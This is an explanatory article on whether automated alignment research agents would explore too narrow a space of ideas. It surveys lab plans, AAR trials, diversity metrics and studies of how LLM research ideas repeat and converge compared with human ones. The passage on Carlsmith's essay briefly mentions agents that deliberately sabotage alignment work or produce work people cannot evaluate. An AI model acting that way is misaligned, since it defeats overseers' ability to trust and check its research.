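# Would automated alignment research explore too narrow a space of ideas?

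## What is automated alignment research, and what would make it too narrow?

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people who check them. Much of it is experimental. Researchers train a model in a new way, test how it behaves and try to explain what they see. In automated alignment research, this work is done by AI agents called automated alignment researchers (AARs), which propose alignment methods, run the experiments and build on the results with little human help.

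A developer that has one such agent can run thousands of copies of it. But copies of one model may have much the same ideas, so they could converge on the same few approaches to safety, however many of them run, and leave others untried. Convergence is not necessarily harmful, because a good research team would also settle on a method if it worked best.

### The plan to automate alignment research

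Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, proposed the plan in 2022. Leike argued that people didn't need to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. They could aim for a minimal viable product, an AI system aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning its more capable successors. The field had more ideas than people to pursue them, so agents would turn computing power into progress. Leike also thought that judging an idea was easier than coming up with one. This suggested sampling many ideas from a model and keeping the best, which raised the question of how good the best of 100 or of a million would be.

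That last argument holds only if a million samples contain ideas that a hundred would not. If a model cycles through the same forty proposals, the best of a million samples will be no better than the best of those forty.

OpenAI took up the plan in 2023, aiming to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then scale it with vast amounts of computing power. In AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike distinguished designing and running experiments from deciding what to work on next. Leike expected machine learning in general to automate the experiments, so the particular job of safety researchers was to automate the choice of directions and ideas. Convergence would also matter most in that choice.

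In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for automation because safety work needs to keep pace with AI development. If AI labour accelerates the development of more capable AI while safety work still depends on slow and scarce humans, they will probably run out of time. He adds that a system able to do alignment research at the level of top experts should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so it makes sense to build that system first. Humans could still supervise it; Carlsmith reserves the term "hand-off" for the later point when they no longer play a meaningful part. Most of the essay concerns agents that deliberately sabotage their work or produce work people cannot evaluate. Convergence is a different worry, because honest and capable agents could still all try the same approach.

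By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both publicly pursuing the plan. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. It also said it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that such a system can also be an alignment researcher. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, puts building this researcher and "iterating with it on the alignment problem" first among the company's aims. Pachocki writes that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models carry what they learn in training into new situations, and that people seem unlikely to find one soon without help from more powerful AI.

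Leike has since moved to Anthropic, and wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that a human-level automated alignment researcher was pretty close, and that Claude, the company's model, was already writing almost all research code and doing most of the transcript reading. In August 2026 Anthropic said it would go on to study automated alignment training on production-grade models. Google DeepMind has committed to less. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe an effort to align the near-future Gemini models that may drive AI research. Those models would need to be aligned before anyone could trust them with alignment research, but the effort is not a plan to hand the research over to them.

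### One research cycle

A research cycle consists of choosing a problem, proposing a method, testing it and judging the result. The range of ideas could narrow at each step. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes a system of automated alignment researchers (AARs) in enough detail to follow one cycle from start to finish.

Chen and colleagues chose ten alignment failures for the agents to work on, such as sycophancy (a model caving to a user's stated belief), and gave them three to five benchmarks to improve for each. They favoured failures that public benchmarks already measure, so the agents never received a problem without a benchmark. They contrasted these failures with work that is hard to supervise, such as drawing out what a model knows but does not report. People also choose the problems at OpenAI. OpenAI reported that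 by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, but that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

Four "librarian" agents surveyed the earlier literature, and five AARs, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, started from that same survey. In each round, an AAR read the survey and the scores so far, searched the web, ranked a few candidate methods and wrote up its top choice as a proposal. Because only the top choice goes forward, the proposals can be narrow even when the model knows of many approaches. If all five AARs rank the same method first, for example, they all propose that method and their other candidates are dropped.

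Every method got about 30 minutes of training on a single chip. Each trial therefore takes little compute, but methods that work only after long training are excluded. A separate program scored the trained model with one number, the geometric mean of its improvements across the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues chose the geometric mean to reward methods that improve every benchmark, but it also gives a score of zero to a method that fixes three benchmarks completely and leaves a fourth unchanged.

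All the agents read the scores on a shared leaderboard before proposing again, and an agent could extend another's code instead of starting afresh. This sharing reduces duplicated effort, but it can also draw every agent towards whatever happened to score well early. In Anthropic's first AAR trial, in April 2026, the researchers suggested a different starting place to each of nine copies of Claude to keep them from pursuing near-identical ideas (Anthropic, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, 2026).

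### Near-identical ideas, few families, few programmes

"Too narrow" can describe the wording of individual ideas, the methods agents try on one problem, or the range of problems anyone works on. Fixing one may not help with the others.

Near-identical ideas are the mildest case, where two agents propose the same method in different words or with one setting changed. This mostly wastes computing time, but a second run can reveal that the first result was a fluke.

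Agents can avoid proposing duplicates and still draw on few method families, which are groups of methods that share a central mechanism. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had their AARs work on training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels, a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. They sorted the proposals into eleven families. In self-training, for example, a model learns from its own outputs, while in data filtering it learns only from the examples that look reliable. Nine distinct versions of self-training still belong to one family, and all nine fail if self-training has a flaw that no variant fixes.

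In the widest sense, narrowness concerns which research programmes get worked on. Agents might spread evenly over all eleven families while nobody works on some other part of alignment. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes three kinds of work: running alignment experiments, the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for and how to measure it, and the direct work of making a particular system more aligned. Current agents are best suited to running experiments. If effort goes wherever agents are useful, the field could narrow even while each agent is inventive within its task. Measurements made inside a trial will miss this, because the people running the trial choose the problem before the agents start.

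OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announces a $7.5 million grant for outside work, that alignment research must "scale diversity" as well as keep pace, and that no single organisation can do all of it.

### Exploration and exploitation

Any search with a limited budget has to divide it between exploitation (using the best option found so far) and exploration (trying options whose value is still unknown). Exploration usually means giving something up now for a benefit that may come later or not at all.

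Suppose a known method gains 0.3 points each time a team uses it, and an untested one has a one-in-five chance of working, in which case it gains 0.8 each time, and otherwise gains nothing. For a single experiment, the known method is the better bet, since the untested one gains only 0.16 on average. Over ten experiments, a team that tries the untested method first and then keeps whichever is better expects to gain 3.76, compared with 3.0 for a team that uses only the known method. In this example, trying the untested method first is the better bet for any team with three or more experiments to run.

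A group gives up even less by exploring when many agents work at once. One agent can test an unlikely idea while eight others use the known method, and all nine benefit if the idea works. But this requires one agent to choose differently from the rest, and nine copies with the same information and the same estimates will all make the same choice, even though each choice may look sensible on its own. Converging late in a search, after the alternatives have been fairly tested, is ordinary exploitation, but converging at the start is harder to defend unless the agents already have good reasons for their preference.

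### Too narrow compared with what?

Whether a search is too narrow depends on the range it ought to cover. One candidate is the range that human researchers cover, which people can measure by collecting ideas from human and automated researchers on the same problem and comparing the spread. Chen and colleagues, for instance, gathered 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers on seven of their ten alignment failures. A set that small is better evidence of what researchers typically propose than of the full range of their ideas. The human range could also be too narrow itself, in which case an automated search could match it and still be too narrow.

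The other candidate is the range of ideas that solving the problem requires. This range matters most in the end, but nobody knows what it is. If a widely used method turns out to be sufficient, a very narrow search will do. In the introduction to their conversation, *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano, who pioneered the training of models from human feedback, thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and that the hope is for AIs to work out the solution. On that view, the agents have to find something the field does not yet have, so covering the familiar human range would not be enough.

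A set of ideas can be too narrow by one of these two measures but not by the other. Machine ideas might span a smaller range than human ideas and still include the one that works, or span a larger range and miss it. Agents also do not have to cover the whole range alone. Wen and colleagues want AARs to take over well-specified problems so that people have more time for vaguer and riskier bets. If people do spend the time that way, the field as a whole could become broader even if the agents' ideas are narrow. If laboratories instead move people and computing power to whatever the agents do well, the field would become narrower.

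### Measuring the spread of ideas

The simplest measure is a duplicate count. A program turns each idea's text into a list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. For two ideas with vectors *a* and *b*, the usual similarity is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

which equals 1 when the vectors point the same way. Researchers pick a threshold, treat any pair above it as duplicates, and report what share of the ideas remains once they drop the repeats. The result moves with the threshold. And the nine self-training recipes from before could all pass as distinct.

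To see how ideas spread over method families, researchers use entropy. If *pᵢ* is the share of ideas in family *i*, then

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

in bits, where empty families add nothing. Entropy is zero when every idea lies in one family, and it reaches its maximum, log₂ *k*, when ideas fall equally into all *k* families. Evenness is entropy divided by that maximum, *H* / log₂ *k*, so that 1 means equal use of every family. Raising 2 to the power *H* turns the bits into something easier to picture: the number of equally used families that would give the same entropy.

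If nine agents have one idea each and every idea is in a different family, each family's share is 1/9 and the entropy is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If seven of the ideas are in one family and the other two are each in a family of their own, the entropy is (7/9) × 0.363 + 2 × (1/9) × 3.170, or 0.99 bits, about the same as for two equally used families. The table adds two more cases and gives evenness for a scheme of eleven families, as in the trial by Wen and colleagues.

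| How nine agents divide | Entropy (bits) | Evenness | Equivalent number of equally used families |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in each of nine families | 3.17 | 0.92 | 9 |
| Seven in one, one in each of two others | 0.99 | 0.29 | 2.0 |
| Five in one, four in another | 0.99 | 0.29 | 2.0 |
| All nine in one | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two middle rows have nearly the same entropy but describe rather different teams. One has a dominant approach and two lone dissenters, and the other is split into camps. In the top row, evenness cannot reach 1 because nine agents with one idea each cannot fill eleven families. For the same reason, entropy can fall just because some agents have finished. Five remaining agents can reach at most 2.32 bits, and Wen and colleagues dropped late data points with fewer than five agents still working.

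Entropy treats two families as equally far apart whichever two they are. The Vendi score avoids this by working from the similarity of every pair of ideas. Put the similarities of *n* ideas into a table with 1s along the diagonal, divide every entry by *n*, and compute the table's eigenvalues *λᵢ*, which show how far the set spreads along each independent direction. The score is

exp(−Σ *λᵢ* ln *λᵢ*),

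and it acts as an effective number of distinct ideas. Two wholly unrelated ideas score 2 and two identical ones score 1, while two with a similarity of 0.8 score 1.38. If similarity is 1 within a family and 0 between families, the Vendi score equals 2 to the power *H*, so the team with seven agents in one family scores 1.98.

All of these numbers depend on how somebody draws the families or defines similarity, so they can change even when what the agents did stays the same. Splitting the dominant family of seven into three narrower ones, with three, two and two agents, raises the entropy of the same nine ideas from 0.99 to 2.20 bits, the equivalent of more than four and a half families. Merging all the families into one reduces the entropy to zero.

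Real methods are also hard to sort into families. In the trial by Wen and colleagues, one successful method read the strong model's internal activity, weighted examples by confidence, refined the model with an evolutionary search and averaged the results of 16 runs. Four of the eleven families each describe part of that method, but the labelling model had to assign each idea to only one. If nine agents each invented a new mechanism that fitted none of the ten named families, all nine would be labelled "other", the eleventh family, and the entropy would be zero.

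Comparing entropy figures from different trials also requires care because the trials calculated entropy differently. Wen and colleagues calculated it across the agents working at a given moment. Chen and colleagues calculated it over a sliding window of 41 proposals within a run, using between seven and ten families depending on the alignment failure, and converted it to evenness to make the failures comparable. In such a window, a single agent refining one good method lowers the entropy just as several agents copying one another would.

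## Do language models repeat themselves when asked for research ideas?

Automated researchers run on language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Two years before the AAR trials, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, measured how many different research ideas one such model could produce. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, generate ideas on seven topics: bias, coding, safety, multilinguality, factuality, mathematics and uncertainty. All the ideas had to be about prompting, or how to word the instructions given to a model, because researchers can test such ideas without much computing power.

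### 4,000 ideas, about 200 of them distinct

For each topic, Si and colleagues had the model write 4,000 short ideas. Each request included six worked examples, the titles and abstracts of ten relevant papers, and the titles of all earlier ideas with an instruction not to repeat them. A program marked an idea as a duplicate if its cosine similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas (5%) were not duplicates. The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch, and the total number of distinct ideas eventually levelled off.

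This was a setback for Si and colleagues, who had hoped to pick the best few from a huge number of ideas, much as Leike did. The slowdown also seems to start early. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, ran the same program for only 500 ideas per topic and got 138 distinct ones. Si and colleagues generated eight times as many ideas per topic but got only about 45% more distinct ones, though the comparison is rough because the topics differed.

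The count of 200 depends heavily on the rule for duplicates. Si and colleagues chose the 0.8 threshold after reading sample pairs, but some pairs of different ideas may still cross it. Each new idea had to stay below the threshold when compared with every earlier one, so the test gets harder to pass as the pool grows. Suppose that one in every 200 pairs of different ideas crosses the threshold by accident, independently of the others. The *n*th idea then passes with probability 0.995^(*n* − 1), and over 4,000 ideas those probabilities add up to 200, so a model that never repeated itself would get the same score as Claude.

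In practice, accidental matches probably cluster around a few generic ideas, which would make this effect smaller. The rule can also miss duplicates, since two wordings of one method may score below 0.8. But a total that levels off does not prove that the model had run out of ideas. A long enough list of human ideas might level off under this rule too, and Si and colleagues collected only 49 human ideas.

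### Why reviewers still found the ideas novel

Reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than experts' ideas, despite the repetition. Si and colleagues paid 49 researchers to write one idea each, and took the program's top-ranked ideas on the same topics. Then 79 researchers reviewed the ideas without knowing which were which. The machine ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The overall scores were much closer, at 4.85 and 4.68. The experts may not have offered their best work. Thirty-seven of the 49 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the experts placed their ideas at about the top 43% of their past ideas.

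A set of ideas can be repetitive even if each idea in it is novel. Reviewers judge novelty by comparing an idea with the published work they know, while variety depends on how the ideas in a set compare with one another. If a model proposes the same unpublished method a thousand times and each copy goes to a different reviewer, every reviewer can correctly call it novel. The reviewers in the Stanford study had little chance of noticing any repetition, because the program had removed the duplicates before it ranked the ideas and each reviewer read between two and seven.

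Ideas can also differ from one another and still all exist in the literature already. Gupta and Pruthi checked for this in 50 machine-written research documents, 36 of which they had generated with the Stanford program. They told 13 experts to assume the documents were plagiarized and look for the sources. In 24% of the documents, the experts found that the method either matched one or two earlier papers step by step or took much of its content from two or three papers without credit, and the researchers who wrote those papers confirmed the overlap. Including the cases that Gupta and Pruthi could not confirm raises the share to 36%. One proposal that Si and colleagues had published as an example used a "resonance graph" to measure a model's uncertainty. An earlier paper had called the same thing a weighted adjacency matrix, and the program's automatic plagiarism check had missed the match.

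Gupta and Pruthi did not have the experts check human proposals for copying in the same way, so models may not copy more than people do. Telling experts to expect plagiarism also encourages them to find it, and in four cases the researchers who wrote the source papers lowered the experts' score by two points or more. Still, copying reduces what a field gains from a given number of distinct ideas. If 24% of the 200 ideas on a topic repeated published work, only about 150 would be new.

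Novelty ratings are also a poor guide to whether an idea will work. In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 recruited researchers carried out 24 of the machine ideas and 19 of the experts' ideas, assigned at random within each person's preferred topics. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each, and new reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

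| Average score out of 10 | Machine ideas, before | Machine ideas, after | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The machine ideas' scores fell significantly more than the experts' on all four measures. Their final scores were also lower on all four, but with only 43 projects these differences are not statistically significant. This is a problem for any plan to generate many ideas and pick the best by reading them, because the ideas that read best may not be the ones that work. AARs avoid part of the problem by running experiments, although those in the trial by Chen and colleagues tested only their top-ranked candidates.

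### Do models from different companies have different ideas?

Repetition within one model would matter less if other companies' models repeated different ideas. Seven models with 200 distinct ideas each would supply 1,400 ideas if none overlapped, but only 200 if they all had the same ones. Overlap between companies would also remove a safeguard for alignment. Several laboratories, each automating its own research, could all pursue the same approach without copying one another, and outsiders might mistake their agreement for independent support.

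For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, one model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from a Chinese and an American company, used some of the same phrases to describe a line of iPhone cases. The 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one model if every model had its own way of answering.

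Part of this similarity comes from the request itself, since two answers to the same question share a subject and usually a length and tone. The only baseline Jiang and colleagues give is the similarity of answers to unrelated questions, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the answers of 43 models and picked out pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and the other to a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models do converge, but less than the raw scores suggest.

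Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model label what each answer compared time to, which avoids the trouble with similarity scores. Of 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared it to a river. That is very narrow, but people have made the same comparison since antiquity and might not give much more varied answers. Neither team has human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

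Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models, each from a different company. Participants had to list unusual uses for everyday objects, write a chain of words in which each brought the next to mind, and name ten words as unrelated as possible. In the table, distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity between two participants' answers, so a higher number means more variety.

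| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Distance, models | Distance, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Chain of words | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated words | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The models' answers were about as original as the people's, but much more alike. Similar phrasing explains only part of the gap. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word answers to the test of unusual uses, the distances between answers were 0.71 for models and 0.85 for people. Five models from a single family, Meta's Llama, were almost exactly as varied as the seven unrelated models, so using models from several companies added almost no variety on this test.

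Neither *Artificial Hivemind* nor the creativity tests involved research ideas, and a random group of people online is probably more varied than specialists who have all read the same papers. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to research. They reduced 16,068 papers about language models to 273 recurring concepts, then asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 300 times each, in separate conversations, to choose three concepts that would make a novel but feasible project.

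Of the distinct combinations that either model chose, about 5% were on both lists. With 3.35 million possible combinations, chance alone would produce almost no overlap, so the two models clearly share some preferences. But most of their choices differed, so using both models does widen the search. Their broad themes were more alike. Both favoured interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and especially sparse autoencoders, one of its main tools. *IDEAFix* (2026), which compares models on creative problem-solving, similarly reports that some prompts made individual ideas rarer, but that ideas from different companies' models stayed within a shared range.

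### One direction each for 24 researchers

If researchers each ask a model what to work on next, several may get the same suggestion without knowing it. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot from July 2026 that tested how often this would happen. The team picked 24 researchers, eight each from efficient AI, medical AI and video understanding, but did not involve them in the pilot. They gave Claude Haiku each person's biography and publication titles, and the model wrote one research direction per person.

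At the 0.8 threshold Si and colleagues used, the 24 directions formed 22 distinct groups. Two pairs overlapped, so four of the 24 researchers would have received much the same advice as someone else. All four of those directions dealt with measuring uncertainty in the analysis of clinical images, so anyone sorting the directions by topic would probably put them in one group rather than two.

That is much less repetition than in the Stanford count, as expected with so few ideas, each based on a different profile. But the number of possible matches grows much faster than the number of people. The 24 directions form 276 pairs, of which two matched. At the same rate, each researcher in a similar community of 1,000 would share a direction with about seven others. Two matches are too few for a reliable estimate, but in a larger test with 95 researchers, Xu and colleagues also found that the directions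 became more alike as the number of researchers grew.

Using a stronger model did not make the directions more varied. The average similarity between a direction and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.66 to 0.69 when Xu and colleagues replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the larger test and took the best-fitting of five directions for each person.

### Do newer models repeat themselves less?

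Nobody appears to have repeated the 4,000-idea count on current models, so the 5% figure describes a model from 2024. *FlowPIE* (2026) uses a similar test to compare systems that generate ideas, but its threshold is 0.65 instead of 0.8, so its results are hard to compare with the earlier count.

The 300 choices that Artiles and colleagues collected from each model are the nearest substitute. Claude's choices had a Vendi score, or effective number of distinct ideas, of 56.5, compared with 97.4 for Gemini's and 250.4 for 300 random combinations. So both models repeated themselves a good deal, Claude more than Gemini. *Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?* (Kumar, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) had also found differences between models, with Claude 2 giving more varied research ideas than GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or Gemini 1.0.

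The scores were much higher, at 197.9 for Claude and 182.7 for Gemini, when a model made all 300 choices in one conversation and could see its earlier ones. This is more hopeful than the 2024 result, in which Claude repeated itself despite having the titles of its earlier ideas. But choosing from a list of 273 concepts is easier than inventing a method, and 300 choices may be too few for a model to run out of ideas. Even in the single conversation, 82% of Claude's choices shared at least two of their three concepts with another choice.

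Ideas can also become more alike after a model has written them. Artiles and colleagues had agents develop ten ideas from each model into research reports, running experiments and refining the ideas as they went. Two of Claude's ten ideas were about interpretability at the start, but eight of the ten finished reports were. The change was smaller for Gemini, from four to five.

Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) compared newer and older models in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*. They generated 45,000 ideas on 15 machine learning topics with ten models whose weights anyone can download, including 2025 and 2026 versions from four families. When the models had no papers to read, the average distance between ideas rose by 0.027 from the 2025 versions to the 2026 versions, a small gain in variety that did not hold for every family. Qwen's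 ideas became more varied, while Nemotron's became less so. Average quality without papers fell by about a third of a point out of 10 over the same period.

There is also some evidence that sampling more ideas keeps helping for longer than the Stanford count suggests. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) describes a test that measured how far each of 200 human product ideas was from the nearest machine idea. This measure avoids using a duplicate rule that gets stricter as the pool grows. As the number of machine ideas rose from 100 to 1,000, the average distance fell from 0.546 to 0.478, and it was still falling at the end. But ten times as many ideas reduced the distance by only 12%. For the human idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell from 0.762 to 0.711, so even 1,000 attempts produced nothing very close to it.

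## Is the range of machine ideas narrower than that of human researchers?

Duplicate counts show that models repeat themselves, but people who work on the same problem also have similar ideas. A fair comparison needs human and machine ideas that start from the same material. Several teams published such comparisons in the second half of 2026.

### Ideas from the same earlier papers

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) started from 11,683 published papers, about half from machine learning conferences and half from the journal *Nature Communications*. A model summarised each paper's main idea as a motivation (why the work was needed) and a method (what the researchers did). It also picked out the earlier works, usually about six, that seemed to have led to the idea. Nine other models or versions of models read the titles and abstracts of those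 earlier works and proposed one new idea each.

GPT-5.4-mini, which was one of the nine, sorted all the ideas into seven kinds of motivation and seven kinds of method. The motivations were a contradiction, a missing explanation, overly narrow assumptions, missing evidence, bodies of work that nobody has linked, a risk of failure, and a shortage of resources such as data or computing power. The methods ranged from proving a theorem to building a tool, and included synthesis (combining or reconciling existing work). Two of the researchers checked the labels on 150 papers and largely agreed with them, although they had used the same papers to refine the categories.

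| | Human ideas | Machine ideas (lowest and highest of nine models) |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated by linking separate work | 12.1% | 47.1% to 64.2% |
| Synthesis as the central method | 5.1% | 22.5% to 38.7% |
| Evenness over seven motivations | 0.926 | 0.550 to 0.758 |
| Evenness over seven methods | 0.920 | 0.723 to 0.879 |

The motivations behind people's ideas were as varied as if they were spread equally across 6.1 categories, compared with 2.9 to 4.4 categories for the models. The gap was smaller for methods, at 6.0 for people and 4.1 to 5.5 for the models. These figures are 7 raised to the power of the evenness.

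Pooling the nine models' ideas would not close the gap in motivations. Each model linked separate work in at least 47.1% of its ideas, so any mixture would too. Even if the remaining ideas were split equally among the other six categories, the evenness would be only 0.84.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan had a model reduce each human and machine idea to one sentence, then compared the main verbs. The verb was "integrate" in 34.2% of ideas from the two models they examined, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and in 2.4% of human ideas. People more often replaced one part of an existing method, in 9.1% of their ideas against 0.9% for the models. When the two models read the same earlier papers, their ideas had an average similarity of 0.83 to each other, but only 0.72 and 0.78 to the human idea.

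Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas scored slightly better than people's for identifying a specific obstacle and avoiding generic wording, though the model also tended to link separate work.

The gap was much wider in machine learning than in the natural sciences. In machine learning, linking separate work motivated 59% to 82% of the models' ideas, compared with 14% of human ones. For the *Nature Communications* papers, the figures were 24% to 54% for models and 10% for people. Much alignment research consists of machine learning experiments, so the machine learning figures are probably more relevant to it.

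### Is the comparison fair?

The task itself may encourage models to link separate work. The instructions described the model as "skilled at synthesizing ideas from existing literature". When Chen, Zhao and Cohan tried more neutral wording with two models, the share of ideas that linked separate work fell from 50% to 45% for Qwen3-8B but rose from 52% to 55% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With the neutral wording, though, the models still received half a dozen papers and had to propose one idea, and combining the papers is an obvious way to do that.

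Giving the models more information or more time to reason did not widen their range of ideas either. Both models linked separate work slightly more often when they worked from summaries of the full papers instead of the abstracts. Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, raised the share of ideas linking separate work from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Qwen3-8B's evenness over motivations fell from 0.658 to 0.481.

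A more serious weakness is that a model reconstructed the human ideas from finished papers, after the researchers had run their experiments, revised their explanations and passed peer review. The model was also instructed to describe how each paper departed from earlier work. A project that began as an attempt to combine two methods might end up as a paper about fixing a specific flaw, because the flaw turned out to be the interesting part. The machine ideas were first drafts, so some of the gap may reflect the difference between early and late descriptions of research.

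*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by giving 73 social scientists and 25 models the same questionnaire. Both groups had to predict which features of an academic paper, such as the share of women among its authors, are associated with a discussion of racial or gender inequality, and write a theory to explain the pattern.

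On average, the human theories were 2.2 times as far apart as the machine theories. A clustering program put 92% to 100% of the machine theories into a dense group, depending on the task, but no more than 32% of the human ones. The machine theories were two to three times as long, so length and style might explain some of the difference. Length and style cannot explain why people's predictions were 86% more varied on average, because people and models chose their predictions from the same fixed list.

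This variety did not make the individual theories better. Raters who did not know the source preferred the machine theories. But variety did help in one of the four prediction tasks, predicting which features go with discussions of racial inequality. Individual people and models were about equally accurate, with average scores of 0.411 and 0.416 on a scale from −1 to 1. When Li and colleagues pooled the predictions in each group, people scored 0.584 and models 0.475, because people's errors differed more and so more cancelled out. Pooled accuracy did not differ significantly in the other three tasks.

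### Proposals compared with the research of 2026

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared machine proposals with the work of whole research communities in four fields: machine learning systems (making models cheaper and faster to train and run), code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and automated research. Agents running on six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals, using only literature published by the end of 2025. The team compared these with the 1,136 to 5,188 papers that people published in each field between January and August 2026.

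Before comparing ideas, a model summarised every paper and proposal under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A program found the five proposals most similar to each human paper, and another model judged whether any of them matched the paper under each heading. The idea matching score is the weighted share of headings that have a match. Each heading has the weight

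*w* = −log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of human papers that match another human paper under that heading. Rare kinds of agreement therefore count for more. In machine learning systems, 28.3% of human papers shared their problem with another, which gives a weight of 1.82, but only 4.0% shared their approach, which gives a weight of 4.65.

Idea diversity applies the same judgements within one set of proposals. It is 1 minus the weighted share of headings that a proposal shares with similar proposals in its set. The human level for both scores comes from comparing the 2026 papers with one another. This level was 11% to 14% for idea matching, depending on the field, and 84% to 88% for idea diversity.

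On average, the machine proposals reached 18% of the human level on idea matching, scoring about 2% compared with 12%. They reached 26% of the human level on the literature they cited.

The shortfall in ideas is partly due to the small size of the proposal sets. Most contained 300 proposals, which could hardly cover thousands of papers. Zhong and colleagues therefore had two of the models write as many proposals as there were human papers, which made the sets 3.8 to 17 times larger. Matching rose slowly and then levelled off well below the human level.

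This need not conflict with the product ideas in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, where the average distance from human ideas was still falling at 1,000 machine ideas. A match on approach requires a machine idea to share a human idea's mechanism, and the average distance can fall without any doing so.

### Wider topics, different approaches

Zhong and colleagues also tested whether guidance would help, by giving the agents four different amounts of information:

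- Some knew only the definition of their field.
- Some also saw a list of the field's most common tasks and methods, with the share of papers that used each one.
- Some had one assigned topic each, and chose their own problem within it.
- Some had an assigned topic and could also read what other agents had proposed in earlier rounds.

The table shows DeepSeek-V4-Flash's results in automated research. The task and method counts come from equal numbers of proposals and human papers, and the two scores come from sets of 300 proposals.

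| What the agents had | Distinct tasks | Distinct methods | Idea diversity | Idea matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the field only | 36 | 103 | 23.2% | 1.7% |
| List of common tasks and methods | 39 | 114 | 22.5% | 1.9% |
| Assigned topic | 125 | 191 | 55.8% | 2.1% |
| Assigned topic and peers' proposals | 192 | 220 | 73.6% | 1.8% |
| Human papers | 200 | 268 | 87.5% | 10.5% |

When the agents were assigned topics and could see one another's work, they covered almost as many tasks as people did. This slightly overstates their breadth, because each of their proposals had 2.8 task labels on average, compared with 1.7 for a human paper. Giving the agents the list of common tasks and methods made almost no difference, even though they could see from it which directions were crowded. Different starting points apparently helped them more than knowing what everyone else was doing.

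Without guidance, the agents' most common method was building a benchmark, which made up 27% of their method labels, compared with 7% for people. Chen, Zhao and Cohan had also tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and more than half of its ideas in their study were about linking separate work. The two teams used different labels, so the figures are not directly comparable. But the kind of idea a model produces most often may depend on whether it receives a short reading list or searches the literature itself.

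Covering more topics barely changed how often the agents arrived at the same ideas as people. Idea matching was 1.7% without guidance and 1.8% when the agents had assigned topics and their peers' proposals. With that guidance, their proposals matched 3.1% of human papers on the problem and 0.3% on the approach. Human papers matched one another on the problem 19.1% of the time and on the approach 4.5% of the time.

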